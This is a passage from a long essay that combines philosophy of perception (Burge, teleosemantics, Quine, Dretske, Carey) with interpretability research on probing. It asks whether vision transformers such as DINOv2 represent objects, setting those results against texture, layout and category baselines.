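As Altschul says, this result is conditional. Someone who already accepts Burge's theory has a reason to reject these disjunctions, but someone who takes the disjunctions seriously can reject the theory instead.

Burge's view also limits what probes can show. Two networks could have identical weights even though one was trained in our world and the other in Sharp World. They would compute the same activations when shown the same puddle, so any probe would give the same output for both. If Burge is right, one network represents the puddle correctly and the other doesn't, and we would have to look at how each was trained to find out which.

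In *Review of Tyler Burge*, Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Burge settles questions about content by stipulation. Suppose someone secretly swaps the fly a frog sees for another that looks exactly like it. Does the frog now represent something different, or just "a fly" as before? Burge says that perception represents the particular fly. Schwarz thinks the question is open, and that we could answer it only with an account of what the representation does, such as how it combines with the animal's goals to produce behaviour, which Burge does not give.

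The complaint seems fair, and it also applies to the two identical mugs. If swapping them would change nothing a network does, it is hard to see what could justify claiming that it represents this mug rather than a mug of this kind. A simpler problem with borrowing Burge's method is that an image model does not eat, mate or flee, so it has no needs that could narrow down the causes. A robot controller at least has tasks that depend on whole objects.

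### What selection or training favours

Another group of theories appeals to the animal's history instead of its present needs. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) introduces theories that use functions like this to explain what a mental state is about. These theories have a natural answer to the disjunction problem, which is that a frog responding to dust is making a mistake because eating dust did not help frogs survive.

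A system's history still leaves several candidates for what its signal represents. Ruth Millikan looks at what the rest of the frog needs to make good use of the signal, which suggests that the signal represents food. Karen Neander looks at what the detector itself has the function of responding to, which suggests something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Shea asks which correlations explain how a system came to achieve its results reliably, and he counts learning from feedback as well as evolution. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same difficulty for neurons that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. People disagree about which of the four is right, but they are reluctant to accept them all.

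The choice matters for probes in two of these cases. If an object detector works by responding to closed outlines, it might represent objects on Millikan's approach and closed outlines on Neander's. An experimenter can separate objects from closed outlines by showing the network a drawing of an empty outline, but whether the network's response was an error would still depend on the theory.

In the comments under Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, philosophers argued over whether any such theory can succeed. Frances Egan thought none of the existing theories answers Quine, because whatever natural relation a mental state has to cows, it also has to cow stages and undetached cow parts. Dan Ryder replied that the visual system's tracking mechanism evolved to track objects, because the most natural explanation of its evolution mentions objects. In the same way, he argued,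 we say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. He admitted this might beg the question, but thought anyone who rejected it would have to give up on natural explanations everywhere. Ken Aizawa objected that a frog can get its flies by representing moving black dots, and a primate can get its fruit by representing red, roundish things.

Eric Thomson suggested looking at the brain while someone watches a film in which rabbit parts come together and then pull apart, to see whether the tracking system registers one thing or two. This would distinguish whole rabbits from loose parts but, as Josh Weisberg's objection implies, not from *undetached* parts. Thomson wondered whether that second distinction matters for perception. Would you notice if your perception of a rabbit were swapped for a perception of undetached rabbit parts? The film would also be a good test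 for networks, since a model that groups by object should change its grouping when the object comes apart.

With a trained network, we can put a limit on how strongly training favours objects over an alternative. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on each example. Imagine two versions of a network, one that relies on objects and one that relies on an alternative, which behave identically except where objects and the alternative disagree. Suppose that they disagree on a fraction ε of the training examples, and that the loss on one example is always between 0 and M. Then the average losses of the two versions, L₁ and L₂, can differ by at most εM:

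|L₁ − L₂| ≤ εM

If one picture in 10,000 separates the two and M is 1, their losses differ by at most 0.0001. If no picture separates them, their losses are equal. Fodor made the same point about the frog. Other features of training, such as the network's architecture, may still favour the object version, but the loss gives us no reason to say that training selected it.

For some models, the loss has no direct connection with objects. DINOv2 was trained partly to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Representing objects may help with that, but so may representing textures, colours and typical backgrounds. The training pictures are therefore more informative than the loss, because a researcher can use them to estimate ε for each alternative. Where ε is close to zero, the researcher should be especially wary of setting the alternative aside, since training had little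 chance to discourage it.

### Painted mules and false barns

People can know things without ruling out every possibility. In *Epistemic Operators* (1970), the philosopher Fred Dretske imagines a zoo visitor who sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". The visitor hasn't checked whether they are mules painted to look like zebras. Dretske thinks the visitor still knows they are zebras, because painted mules are not a relevant alternative in a normal zoo.

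Alvin Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976) shows how much the surroundings affect which alternatives can be set aside. A driver named Henry sees a barn and takes it for a barn. He doesn't know that the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look just like barns from the road. Henry happens to be looking at a real one, but most people who hear the story hesitate to say he knows it is a barn. In an ordinary district, he would have known this with the same view and eyesight.

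If we claim only that a probe will group patches correctly in ordinary photographs of rooms, we can ignore any alternative that only rare pictures would separate from objects. We can then set aside sand-coated cones, just as we can set aside painted mules. But if someone uses the probe in a warehouse full of identical boxes, identical neighbours are common, like the barn fronts around Henry, and we have to test them.

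But the claim that the network *represents objects* is different. Painted mules are unlikely because someone would have to go to the trouble of painting them. Nothing so unusual is needed for a network to group by category, since category is a useful cue in nearly every picture. Pictures that would reveal its use of this cue are rare, but their rarity is no evidence that the network doesn't use it. If anything, it suggests that the network does, because the inequality above implies that rare exceptions put little pressure on the network to stop. So a rare test case can be irrelevant to whether the probe will keep working and still be the best evidence about what the network represents.

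Dretske's view also implies that the visitor knows the animals are zebras but doesn't know that they aren't painted mules, although being a zebra obviously rules out being a mule. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. A claim about a probe avoids the problem if it names its alternatives, because it then implies nothing about those it leaves out, such as sand. How many alternatives a user should insist on also depends on how serious a mistake would be.

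### Can infants answer Quine?

Quine thought that children could not represent enduring objects until they had learned the linguistic tools for talking about them, such as plurals, number words and "same". The infant experiments seem to refute this directly. In 2011 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a debate on Carey's book *The Origin of Concepts*, with her summary, commentaries by other researchers, and her reply. The debate covered the whole book, but one commentary addressed whether her infant data refute Quine's view.

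Hill (2011), in *Can Carey answer Quine?*, argues that Carey's experiments alone can't rule out Quine's reinterpretations. In one experiment, five-month-olds seemed surprised when a flat screen rotated backwards, apparently through the space where a solid object they had just seen stood. The obvious explanation is that they expected the object to go on existing. But Quine could say that they expected one object stage to be followed by others, each joined smoothly to the last, and were surprised when the series seemed to stop.

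Hill thinks a different argument does exclude Quine's alternative. To represent something as a *stage of an object*, an infant must already represent the object, so Quine's alternative is that infants represent both objects and stages. Forming representations takes time and energy, and we have no evidence for the extra representations of stages, so we should prefer the simpler view.

Carey rejects Hill's argument, even though it was meant to help her case. In her reply, *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, she reads Quine as describing an infant who has only sensory snapshots and associations between them. On this reading, the infant doesn't take a snapshot to be *of an object*, so Hill's argument fails. Carey concedes that one could restate any single expectation, including the one about the rotating screen, as a statistical relation between snapshots, but she rejects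 this alternative because it is less simple.

Carey's version of Quine matters more for neural networks, because a sceptic is most likely to say that they learn "just statistical relations between patches". Simplicity is also a weaker reply to this version. A large network can store a huge number of separate associations without taking longer to process an image, so we can't assume that it has found the simpler solution.

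Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, has a better argument than simplicity against the snapshot theory. Two-month-olds have seen things disappear behind other things thousands of times, but have probably never seen a rod go into a cylinder. If they learned one association at a time, they should master the common event long before the rare one. Instead, the expectations about both appear at about two months. The snapshot theory can explain any single result, but it has trouble explaining why the expectations appear together. Researchers could look for the same pattern in a network by testing copies saved at different points in training. If the network learned to group objects across a fence, behind a glass and under a net at about the same time, although fences were far more common in its training pictures, a store of separate associations would be a poor explanation.

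In a commentary published alongside Carey's summary, Burge objects to the idea that perceiving an object requires representing what makes it the same object over time. He thinks it is enough that the perceptual system works in a way that lets the perceiver track objects. The review of his book compares this to the solar system, which obeys Kepler's laws without representing them. It would therefore be unreasonable to require finding a definition of "same object" in a network's activations before crediting it with representing objects. Carey agrees that infants might track objects by perception alone, but she credits them with a *concept* because they also use objects in other reasoning, for instance when they crawl to the bucket that holds more crackers.

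Carey also had to answer Edouard Machery's charge that she let her intuitions decide what infants represent. She replied that she had spent years working out from data what children mean by words like "alive" and "heavy", and that they often mean something no adult does. A network's "object" could likewise match neither our notion nor any row of the table, in which case the pattern of errors is the best guide to what it is.

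### Where is a network's home?

To apply either Burge's theory or the theories based on selection, we need to know which environment shaped the system. For a frog, that is roughly the ponds where its ancestors lived, even if the frog lives in a laboratory. For a network, we may disagree about which environment that is, even with a complete record of its training.

Suppose a network trained on photographs of people's homes now works in a warehouse, where it treats two touching, identical boxes as one thing. Whether this is a mistake depends on which environment counts as the network's own. It could be the set of training images. If those almost never showed identical things touching, they hardly separated "same object" from "same-looking region", and there is little reason to call the response an error about objects. It could instead be the rooms where people took the photographs. These contained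 solid things that someone could pick up, so perhaps the network represents objects and has got the boxes wrong. But people's ability to pick things up affected its training only through what the pictures looked like. The warehouse could also count as the network's environment now, especially if its owners have trained it further on pictures taken there.

The first answer seems the most defensible for a model trained only on images, because only the images changed its weights. It also gives the least support for using the word "object". If objects and an alternative can't be told apart in such a model's training images, a researcher has to test the alternative and can't dismiss it by appealing to training.

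When a robot learns by handling things, its training separates objects from same-looking regions, at least for things it can lift. If it grasps one of two touching boxes and tries to lift both, only one comes up, and the failed attempt can change its weights.

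## Ruling out the probe, the image layout and texture

Some alternative explanations are easy to test. To see how much of a score comes from the probe itself, a researcher only has to retrain it on different labels. Checking whether the score reflects the usual layout of photographs takes little more than counting. Texture is harder to rule out, because researchers have to make pictures in which texture no longer goes with the object, and they still disagree about how to do that.

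### Arbitrary labels

A probe has a training phase of its own, so it might learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that sort words into 45 parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. They kept the probe and the activations but replaced the labels. Each word in the vocabulary received a random label and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. They called this a control task. Grammar is no help with it, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

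selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the arbitrary labels

The activations came from ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe was right about 97.2% of words with the real labels and 71.2% with the arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe, a neural network with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo because it can learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. When Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer to 10 units, the score on arbitrary labels fell to 80.6%, while the score on real labels barely changed, at 97.2%.

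Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there. Early layers of a vision model could have a similar advantage if they preserve a patch's colour and position more clearly than later layers do.

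They also trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. One of these probes had the same form as the same-object probe, xᵀWy + b. It scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a control task, so its selectivity was just 6.6. A probe that multiplies the features of two inputs can memorise a lot, so a same-object probe needs a control task more than a plain linear probe does.

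*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticises control tasks for being too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, so a probe needs information about the context, whereas a control task always gives "love" the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that gets the answers by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48% on arbitrary labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The likely reason is that arbitrary labels don't isolate the probe completely, because learning them requires knowing which word is which, and that information comes from the model.

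A different approach is to count the bits needed to send someone the correct labels when they already have the activations. The count goes up if the probe makes errors or is complicated, so memorising the labels also raises it. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this measure doesn't require the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

The subtraction is still useful, especially when the arbitrary labels depend on the alternative explanation the researcher wants to rule out. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers transplant them. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One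 control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only position still predicts the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

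The second control would be easy to apply to images. A researcher could take all the patches from one square of the grid, across thousands of photographs, and shuffle the labels among them. A new probe trained on the shuffled labels could learn only how often an object covers that square. If it did as well as the real probe, image layout would be enough to explain the real probe's score.

High selectivity does not show that a model represents objects, because a probe that reads texture would be highly selective too. Textures correlate with objects in photographs but not with random labels. Random labels can therefore expose a probe that memorises, but not one that reads the wrong property from the network. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which goes too far for objects.

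### Untrained networks and flexible probes

A researcher can also keep the labels and replace the network with a copy that has random weights. The copy has learned nothing about objects, but it still receives every patch's pixels and position and mixes information between patches. If a probe does equally well on this copy, training hasn't contributed anything the probe uses.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (Tangemann et al., 2026) used this baseline for 25 vision transformers. Probes separated figure from ground much better in the trained models than in randomly initialised versions, so the architecture alone can't explain the result. But this is a weak test, because a network that had learned only to tell fur from grass would also pass it.

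Researchers also have to choose how flexible the probe should be. The usual argument for a simple probe is that a flexible one may compute the property itself. But the network may encode the property in a form that a simple probe can't read. Tangemann and colleagues chose linear probes because the network's next layer also begins with linear operations, so it has access to whatever a linear probe can read. They accept that a more powerful probe might have succeeded where theirs failed.

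A linear probe won't work for grouping, because it can't express that two patches match. A quadratic probe can, but it is much larger. In a model with 1,024 numbers per patch, a linear probe for figure and ground has 1,024 weights and a constant, while a full quadratic probe has more than a million weights. The quadratic form still makes sense because attention also compares two patches by multiplying their features, so the network could use what such a probe finds. It is reasonable to use the simplest probe that can express the property and to publish its score on arbitrary labels too.

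### A cat with elephant skin

The dispute about texture began with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build their description of an image from small neighbouring regions. They were the standard vision models before transformers. Many researchers believed that CNNs recognised things by shape, as people mostly do. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested this on networks trained with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

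The researchers first tried silhouettes and edge drawings, which contain shape and hardly any texture. The networks did much worse than people, but this might have been because their training included no such pictures. The researchers then used an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. It could turn a photograph of a cat into a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and then picked a category.

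Counting only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went with the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for three other CNNs. The CNNs' answers more often matched the texture, so a typical CNN labelled the cat with elephant texture an elephant.

The preference for texture came at least partly from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images went by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Training on ordinary photographs seems to have done little to favor shape, since either cue was usually enough to identify the category.

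*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems with the experiments with conflicting images. The "textures" also carried colours and pieces of outline. The algorithm painted them over the background as well, so texture filled the whole image while the shape filled only part of it. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have biased them towards shape.

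Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that a ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same ratio as one that scores 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose among all their usual labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21%. Most answers matched neither, so the ratio was based on a minority of the responses. Many of the images are also poor. In one, a keyboard covered in elephant texture is unrecognisable.

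Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid mainly destroys the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified these versions of 800 photographs. The table gives each one's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original photographs.

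| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer trained with captions (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy on the smoothed images, but just over a quarter when shuffling broke up the parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images, however, depended much more on texture.

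### Why the two designs disagree

A conflict test shows which cue determines a network's answer when two cues disagree, while a suppression test shows how much its accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. Imagine a network that adds up points of evidence. In an ordinary picture of a cat, the texture gives "cat" 3 points, the shape gives it 2, and no other category gets more than 1. If we remove either cue, "cat" still gets the most points, so accuracy doesn't fall. But if we give the cat elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2. The network then answers "elephant" every time, although it can classify the ordinary picture correctly without texture.

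Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture because the pattern repeats, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises bottles from their necks could therefore be classed as texture-biased in one study and shape-reliant in the other.

The suppression results also depend on how much of each cue an edit removes. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, with nearly the same settings as in the experiment, the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling on the 6-by-6 grid left 18% of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy under shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the cue it targets.

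Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image by a fixed set of features that doesn't come from any of the tested networks. They then calculated a ratio J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is

damage = 1 − J(edited images) / J(original images)

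For example, if an edit reduces the ratio from 2.0 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape. They applied each edit at many strengths and compared edits that did similar damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which supports the earlier conclusion that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape.

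This doesn't settle the matter either, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the edits, using warping instead of shuffling and an ordinary blur instead of the edge-preserving filter. Blur softens outlines as well as surfaces. In one typical setting, it reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value, so some of the accuracy the CNNs lost may have depended on shape.

Someone testing a probe needs to know whether it still works when the texture gives no clue to the answer, not which cue a classifier prefers. They can replace the texture completely, instead of weakening it, without giving the network evidence for a competing answer.

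### Figure and ground in 25 vision transformers

Tangemann and colleagues did this for figure and ground. They used photographs that each contain one dominant object, with its outline marked, and trained a linear probe to classify patches as figure or ground, leaving out patches that contained both. The 25 models had learned from very different tasks, such as naming categories, matching images to captions and filling in missing patches. For each model, the researchers kept the layer whose probe did best on a separate set of photographs.

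The probes classified between 95.8% and 98.2% of patches correctly on new photographs, but these scores are less impressive when compared with the baselines. The location baseline records how often each square of the grid contained figure in the training photographs, then predicts the same map for every new picture. It was right on 79.8% of patches because photographers tend to put their subject near the middle. The region-size baseline receives the correct regions and picks out the figure by area alone. It simulates a network that separates textures perfectly and then applies a crude rule, and it scored 92.4%. Two similar baselines used a region's overlap with the centre of the image and its distance from the centre.

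The researchers then kept the outlines and filled each region with a random texture or a flat colour. They did not retrain the probes. A probe that had learned to label fur as figure and grass as ground should fail on these images.

Replacing the textures removes clues about what kind of thing is in each region, but it makes the border between the regions easier to find, since the whole figure now has one texture and the whole background another. A network could separate the two by texture and then guess from their sizes which is the figure. Tangemann and colleagues noticed that this strategy did very well, so they added versions in which a straight line divides the figure into two differently filled parts. Even averaged over all versions, the region-size baseline scored 94.4%.

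They also made artificial images to test four shape cues that may influence which region people see as the figure: whether it is surrounded by the other region, bulges outwards (convexity), has mirror symmetry, or has parallel edges like a ribbon. The table compares the probes trained on photographs with the strongest baseline in each test.

| Test images | Accuracy of the 25 probes (%) | Strongest baseline (%) | Probes above it |
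|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 95.8 to 98.2 | 92.4 (region size) | 25 |
| Replaced textures | 85.8 to 98.6 | 94.4 (region size) | 16 |
| Surrounded shape | 78.7 to 98.6 | 72.1 (location) | 25 |
| Convex region | 55.5 to 73.0 | 55.0 (overlap with centre) | 25 |
| Symmetric region | 50.1 to 56.7 | 52.3 (region size) | 8 |
| Parallel edges | 49.8 to 65.2 | 62.7 (region size) | 2 |

The probe on the large version of BEiT-3, a model trained on masked images and text, had the best result on replaced textures. It scored 98.6% on those images and 98.1% on ordinary photographs, so it can't depend on the usual textures of objects and backgrounds.

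Nine models fell below the region-size baseline. The lowest four were two versions each of FlexiViT and AugReg, all trained to name categories. The smaller FlexiViT dropped from 95.8% to 85.8%. The other five were the original DINO and the smaller versions of DINOv2, BEiT, SigLIP 2 and DeiT III. On replaced textures, these nine are exceptions to Tangemann and colleagues' claim that all their models clearly beat the simple baselines. For these models, the test can't rule out texture borders combined with a crude rule. It also doesn't show that they rely on size, because the baseline is given perfect regions.

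The surrounded shapes are a better test of that explanation. Each image contains a random shape with background on every side. Half of the shapes are small and away from the centre, and the other half fill 50 to 60% of the image. Size and location are therefore poor guides, and the region-size baseline falls to 66.0%. All 25 probes beat every baseline, which is good evidence against a simple layout explanation for most of the models, though the probe on the smaller FlexiViT reached only 78.7%, against 72.1% for the location baseline.

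The weak models did worse with flat colours than with new textures. Large areas of pure colour are unusual in photographs, so these failures may be partly due to the strangeness of the images. When Tangemann and colleagues trained new probes directly on images with replaced textures, the score for the smaller FlexiViT rose from 85.8% to 96.4%. Its activations did contain enough information to separate figure from ground in these images, but the probe trained on photographs hadn't learned to use it. Several cues give the right answer in ordinary photographs, so training a probe on photographs doesn't favour the cue that will still work elsewhere.

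The results for symmetry are close to chance. BEiT-3's large version, the best model on replaced textures, scored 50.1%. But when the researchers trained probes on the symmetry images, the large DINOv2 reached 81.8%. Its activations contain information that distinguishes the symmetric regions, but the figure-ground probe doesn't reliably classify these regions as figures. This may not be a difference from human vision, because psychologists disagree about how much symmetry influences what people see as figures.

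The results for parallel edges are harder to interpret. Only the large versions of DINOv2 (65.2%) and BEiT-3 (63.5%) beat the crude rules' baseline of 62.7%, and only slightly. However, in some models, later layers favoured the parallel stripes much more strongly than the layer chosen using photographs, which suggests that those models are somewhat sensitive to parallel edges.

Probes on the early layers did better than chance on photographs but performed at about chance on the artificial images. The probes were probably reading surface features that usually accompany a figure. Someone who had tested only photographs might have concluded instead that these layers separate figure from ground.

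In most of the 25 models, then, some layer separates figure from ground using shape cues, above all whether one region surrounds another. The models don't need familiar textures or recognisable outlines for this, although they may still use them when available. This is a narrower finding than "the network represents objects". The random shapes aren't objects in Spelke's sense, since nothing about them suggests they would move as a unit. A puddle on a pavement is also surrounded, so a probe that relies on this cue would presumably call it a figure.

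The study also doesn't show that the models keep individual objects apart. Each photograph had one dominant object, and a figure-ground probe should give the same answer for two mugs side by side even if the model does distinguish them. Testing whether a model separates the mugs requires testing how it groups patches. Tangemann and colleagues also say that their method can't show how figure-ground information affects anything else the network does. Showing that would require intervening on the activations.

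### Texture-like codes in the human brain

A network may still represent objects even if one of its layers fails a test like this and its activations can't distinguish a real object from a jumble of the same features. The reasoning that would lead us to conclude otherwise would also lead to an odd conclusion about people.

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, studied regions of the human brain that respond selectively to particular categories of things and that many scientists believe underlie our perception of objects. People can easily pick out a picture of a real object among scrambled pictures with similar features in different places, but models built from the activity of these regions could not. The regions seem to register which features are present but not how they fit together, much like a description of a texture.

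Yet people do see the arrangement. Either another part of the brain represents it, or these regions do and the measurements missed it. In the dissertation *Texture and object representation for human visual perception*, Jagadeesh (2022) favours the view that visual cortex supplies a rich set of features, which attention and the demands of the task select and combine.

Recordings from monkeys make it less likely that the coarseness of brain scans explains this result. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing, while the animals viewed new objects that varied separately in shape and texture. The neurons responded to both, but texture was easier to decode. In a matching task, the neural responses grouped images by texture more than by shape, about as strongly as artificial networks did.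 The study likewise suggests that further processing may happen in later regions.

Whether neurons appear to favour objects or textures can depend on when their response is measured. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) recorded neurons in macaques while showing them images from two generators, one for texture-like patterns and one for realistic pictures of objects. After each batch, an algorithm used the neurons' firing rates to choose the next images, so that the images gradually became more stimulating. In the primary visual cortex, this worked in all 10 sessions with textures and in none of the 10 with objects. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, further along the pathway, it worked about equally often with both, in 67 of 106 sessions with textures and 65 with objects. The neurons there responded more to textures at first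 and favoured objects only later in their response. Even then, many seemed to respond to small features that both kinds of image shared, such as a curved edge, rather than to whole objects.

A failure in one place or at one moment is therefore weak evidence about a whole system. But this argument works for people because their ability to pick out the real object is independent evidence that they perceive objects. Without such evidence, we could explain away any failure by saying that some other layer must represent the object.

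A representation is also harder to miss in a network than in a human brain. Nobody can record every neuron in a brain, but a researcher can save a network's activations at every layer for every patch. If a probe fails at one layer, the next step is to probe the others, and then to try a probe that combines several patches or layers. If those also fail, and the model's outputs are the same for real and scrambled objects, it is reasonable to doubt that the model represents how an object's parts fit together.

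## Ruling out closeness, category and parts

A same-object probe, unlike a figure-ground probe, can test whether a model distinguishes one mug from another. Li and colleagues trained such probes on seven vision transformers and concluded that most of these models group patches into objects, although nobody designed them to. Singal re-examined this claim and found that the probe's predictions depend heavily on how close two patches are and whether they share a category.

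### Comparing probes

Li and colleagues used photographs from ADE20K, each divided into 1,369 patches. The table gives three of their probes, where x and y are the activations of two patches from one image and σ turns the result into a probability.

| Probe | Formula | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | σ(Wx + Wy + b) | The total evidence from two patches |
| Quadratic | σ(xᵀWy + b) | Whether the features of two patches match |
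| Category | Σ p(c)q(c), summed over all categories c | Whether two patches show the same kind of thing |

In the last row, p(c) is the estimated probability that the first patch shows category c, such as "car", and q(c) is the corresponding probability for the second patch. The probe calculates p as softmax(W_c x + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The linear probe can't test whether two patches match, so it would fail even on a model that represented objects perfectly. Suppose that each patch on the left mug adds u to the score, each patch on the right mug adds v, and the probe's constant term is b. Two patches on the left mug then score 2u + b, two on the right mug score 2v + b, and a mixed pair scores u + v + b, which is halfway between. If both same-object pairs are above the cutoff for "same", the mixed pair must be above it too. A probe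 that multiplies the two patches' features avoids this problem. If some feature is +1 on the left mug and −1 on the right one, the product is +1 for two patches on the same mug and −1 for a mixed pair.

The category probe tests whether a model represents only what kind of thing each patch shows. If so, this probe would already have all the useful information, and the quadratic probe should do no better. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did better from the middle layers onwards, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the model also distinguishes individuals within a category.

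The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the category probe can give matching patches a low score when their category is uncertain. If it gives "mug" and "bowl" a probability of 0.5 each for both patches, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the probabilities are identical. A quadratic probe might score higher just by comparing the same category information in a better way. It can also combine category with position. A rule such as "same if the patches share a category and lie close together" would presumably beat category alone in most photographs, without representing objects. So the comparison is some evidence against category alone, but it doesn't test category combined with closeness.

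### How good is 90.2%?

The table shows the quadratic probe's accuracy at the best layer of each model, along with two simple rules.

| Model or rule | Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of an image | 90.2 |
| DINOv2, three other sizes | Same | 86.7 to 88.8 |
| Supervised transformer | Naming the category of an image | 84.2 |
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 82.9 |
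| One cutoff on distance | None, apart from the cutoff | 77.2 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3 |
| Always "different" | None | 72.6 |

The distance rule predicts "same" when the distance between two patches is below a cutoff. Li and colleagues call this "patch embedding distance", which could mean distance in the image or a difference between activations. Distance in the image seems more likely, because they describe the rule as capturing statistics of the dataset. Either way, DINOv2-Large scores 13 points above the rule, and MAE scores slightly below it.

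The quadratic probe on DINOv2-Large also beat three measures that have no trained W, only an adjustable cutoff. Two measured the similarity between activations, and the third was the comparison used in the model's own attention. But none of the baselines combines closeness with category, so the probe's 90.2% accuracy could still come from combining the two.

### Three red cars and a red boat

Li and colleagues also made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red bodywork. In the middle layers, it mostly grouped patches of the same individual car. In the later layers, it increasingly grouped patches from all the red cars as one object.

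A simpler image, with two identical cars and a boat, showed the change more precisely. Before layer 12, the probe correctly gave pairs with one patch on each car a score close to 0. The scores then drifted upwards, and by the final layer many were close to 1. Meanwhile, the probe got better at grouping patches within each car. The probe therefore worked best at different layers for grouping one car's patches and for telling the two cars apart.

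The likely reason is that the model loses some information about position. Li and colleagues prove that if two patches have identical pixels and the same position code, a transformer's attention gives them identical outputs, so only position can separate two identical cars. When they trained linear probes to recover each patch's coordinates, the error rose markedly at layer 21 of 24.

In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) define an object by its set of features and point out that location often distinguishes objects that share all their other features. This complicates the demand that a probe shouldn't rely on position, because a model is right to use position to keep two identical mugs apart. The model fails only if it uses distance alone, because it will then also group the handle of one mug with the rim of the mug next to it.

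Position offers a simpler explanation for another result. Li and colleagues took four identical cars, A to D, and subtracted the activations of each patch on car A from those of the matching patch on B, C and D. The differences formed three separate clusters, which they interpret as a code for each object. But every patch on car B lies the same distance and direction from its match on car A, so a code for position alone could produce the same clusters.

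### How the prediction changes with distance

Singal trained same-object probes on DINOv2-Large and its successor, DINOv3-Large, and then looked only at pairs from the same object. If the probe were tracking objects perfectly, the probability it gives to "same" would be high wherever on the object the two patches lay. Instead, it fell with distance, following this formula:

P = a exp(−d/λ) + c

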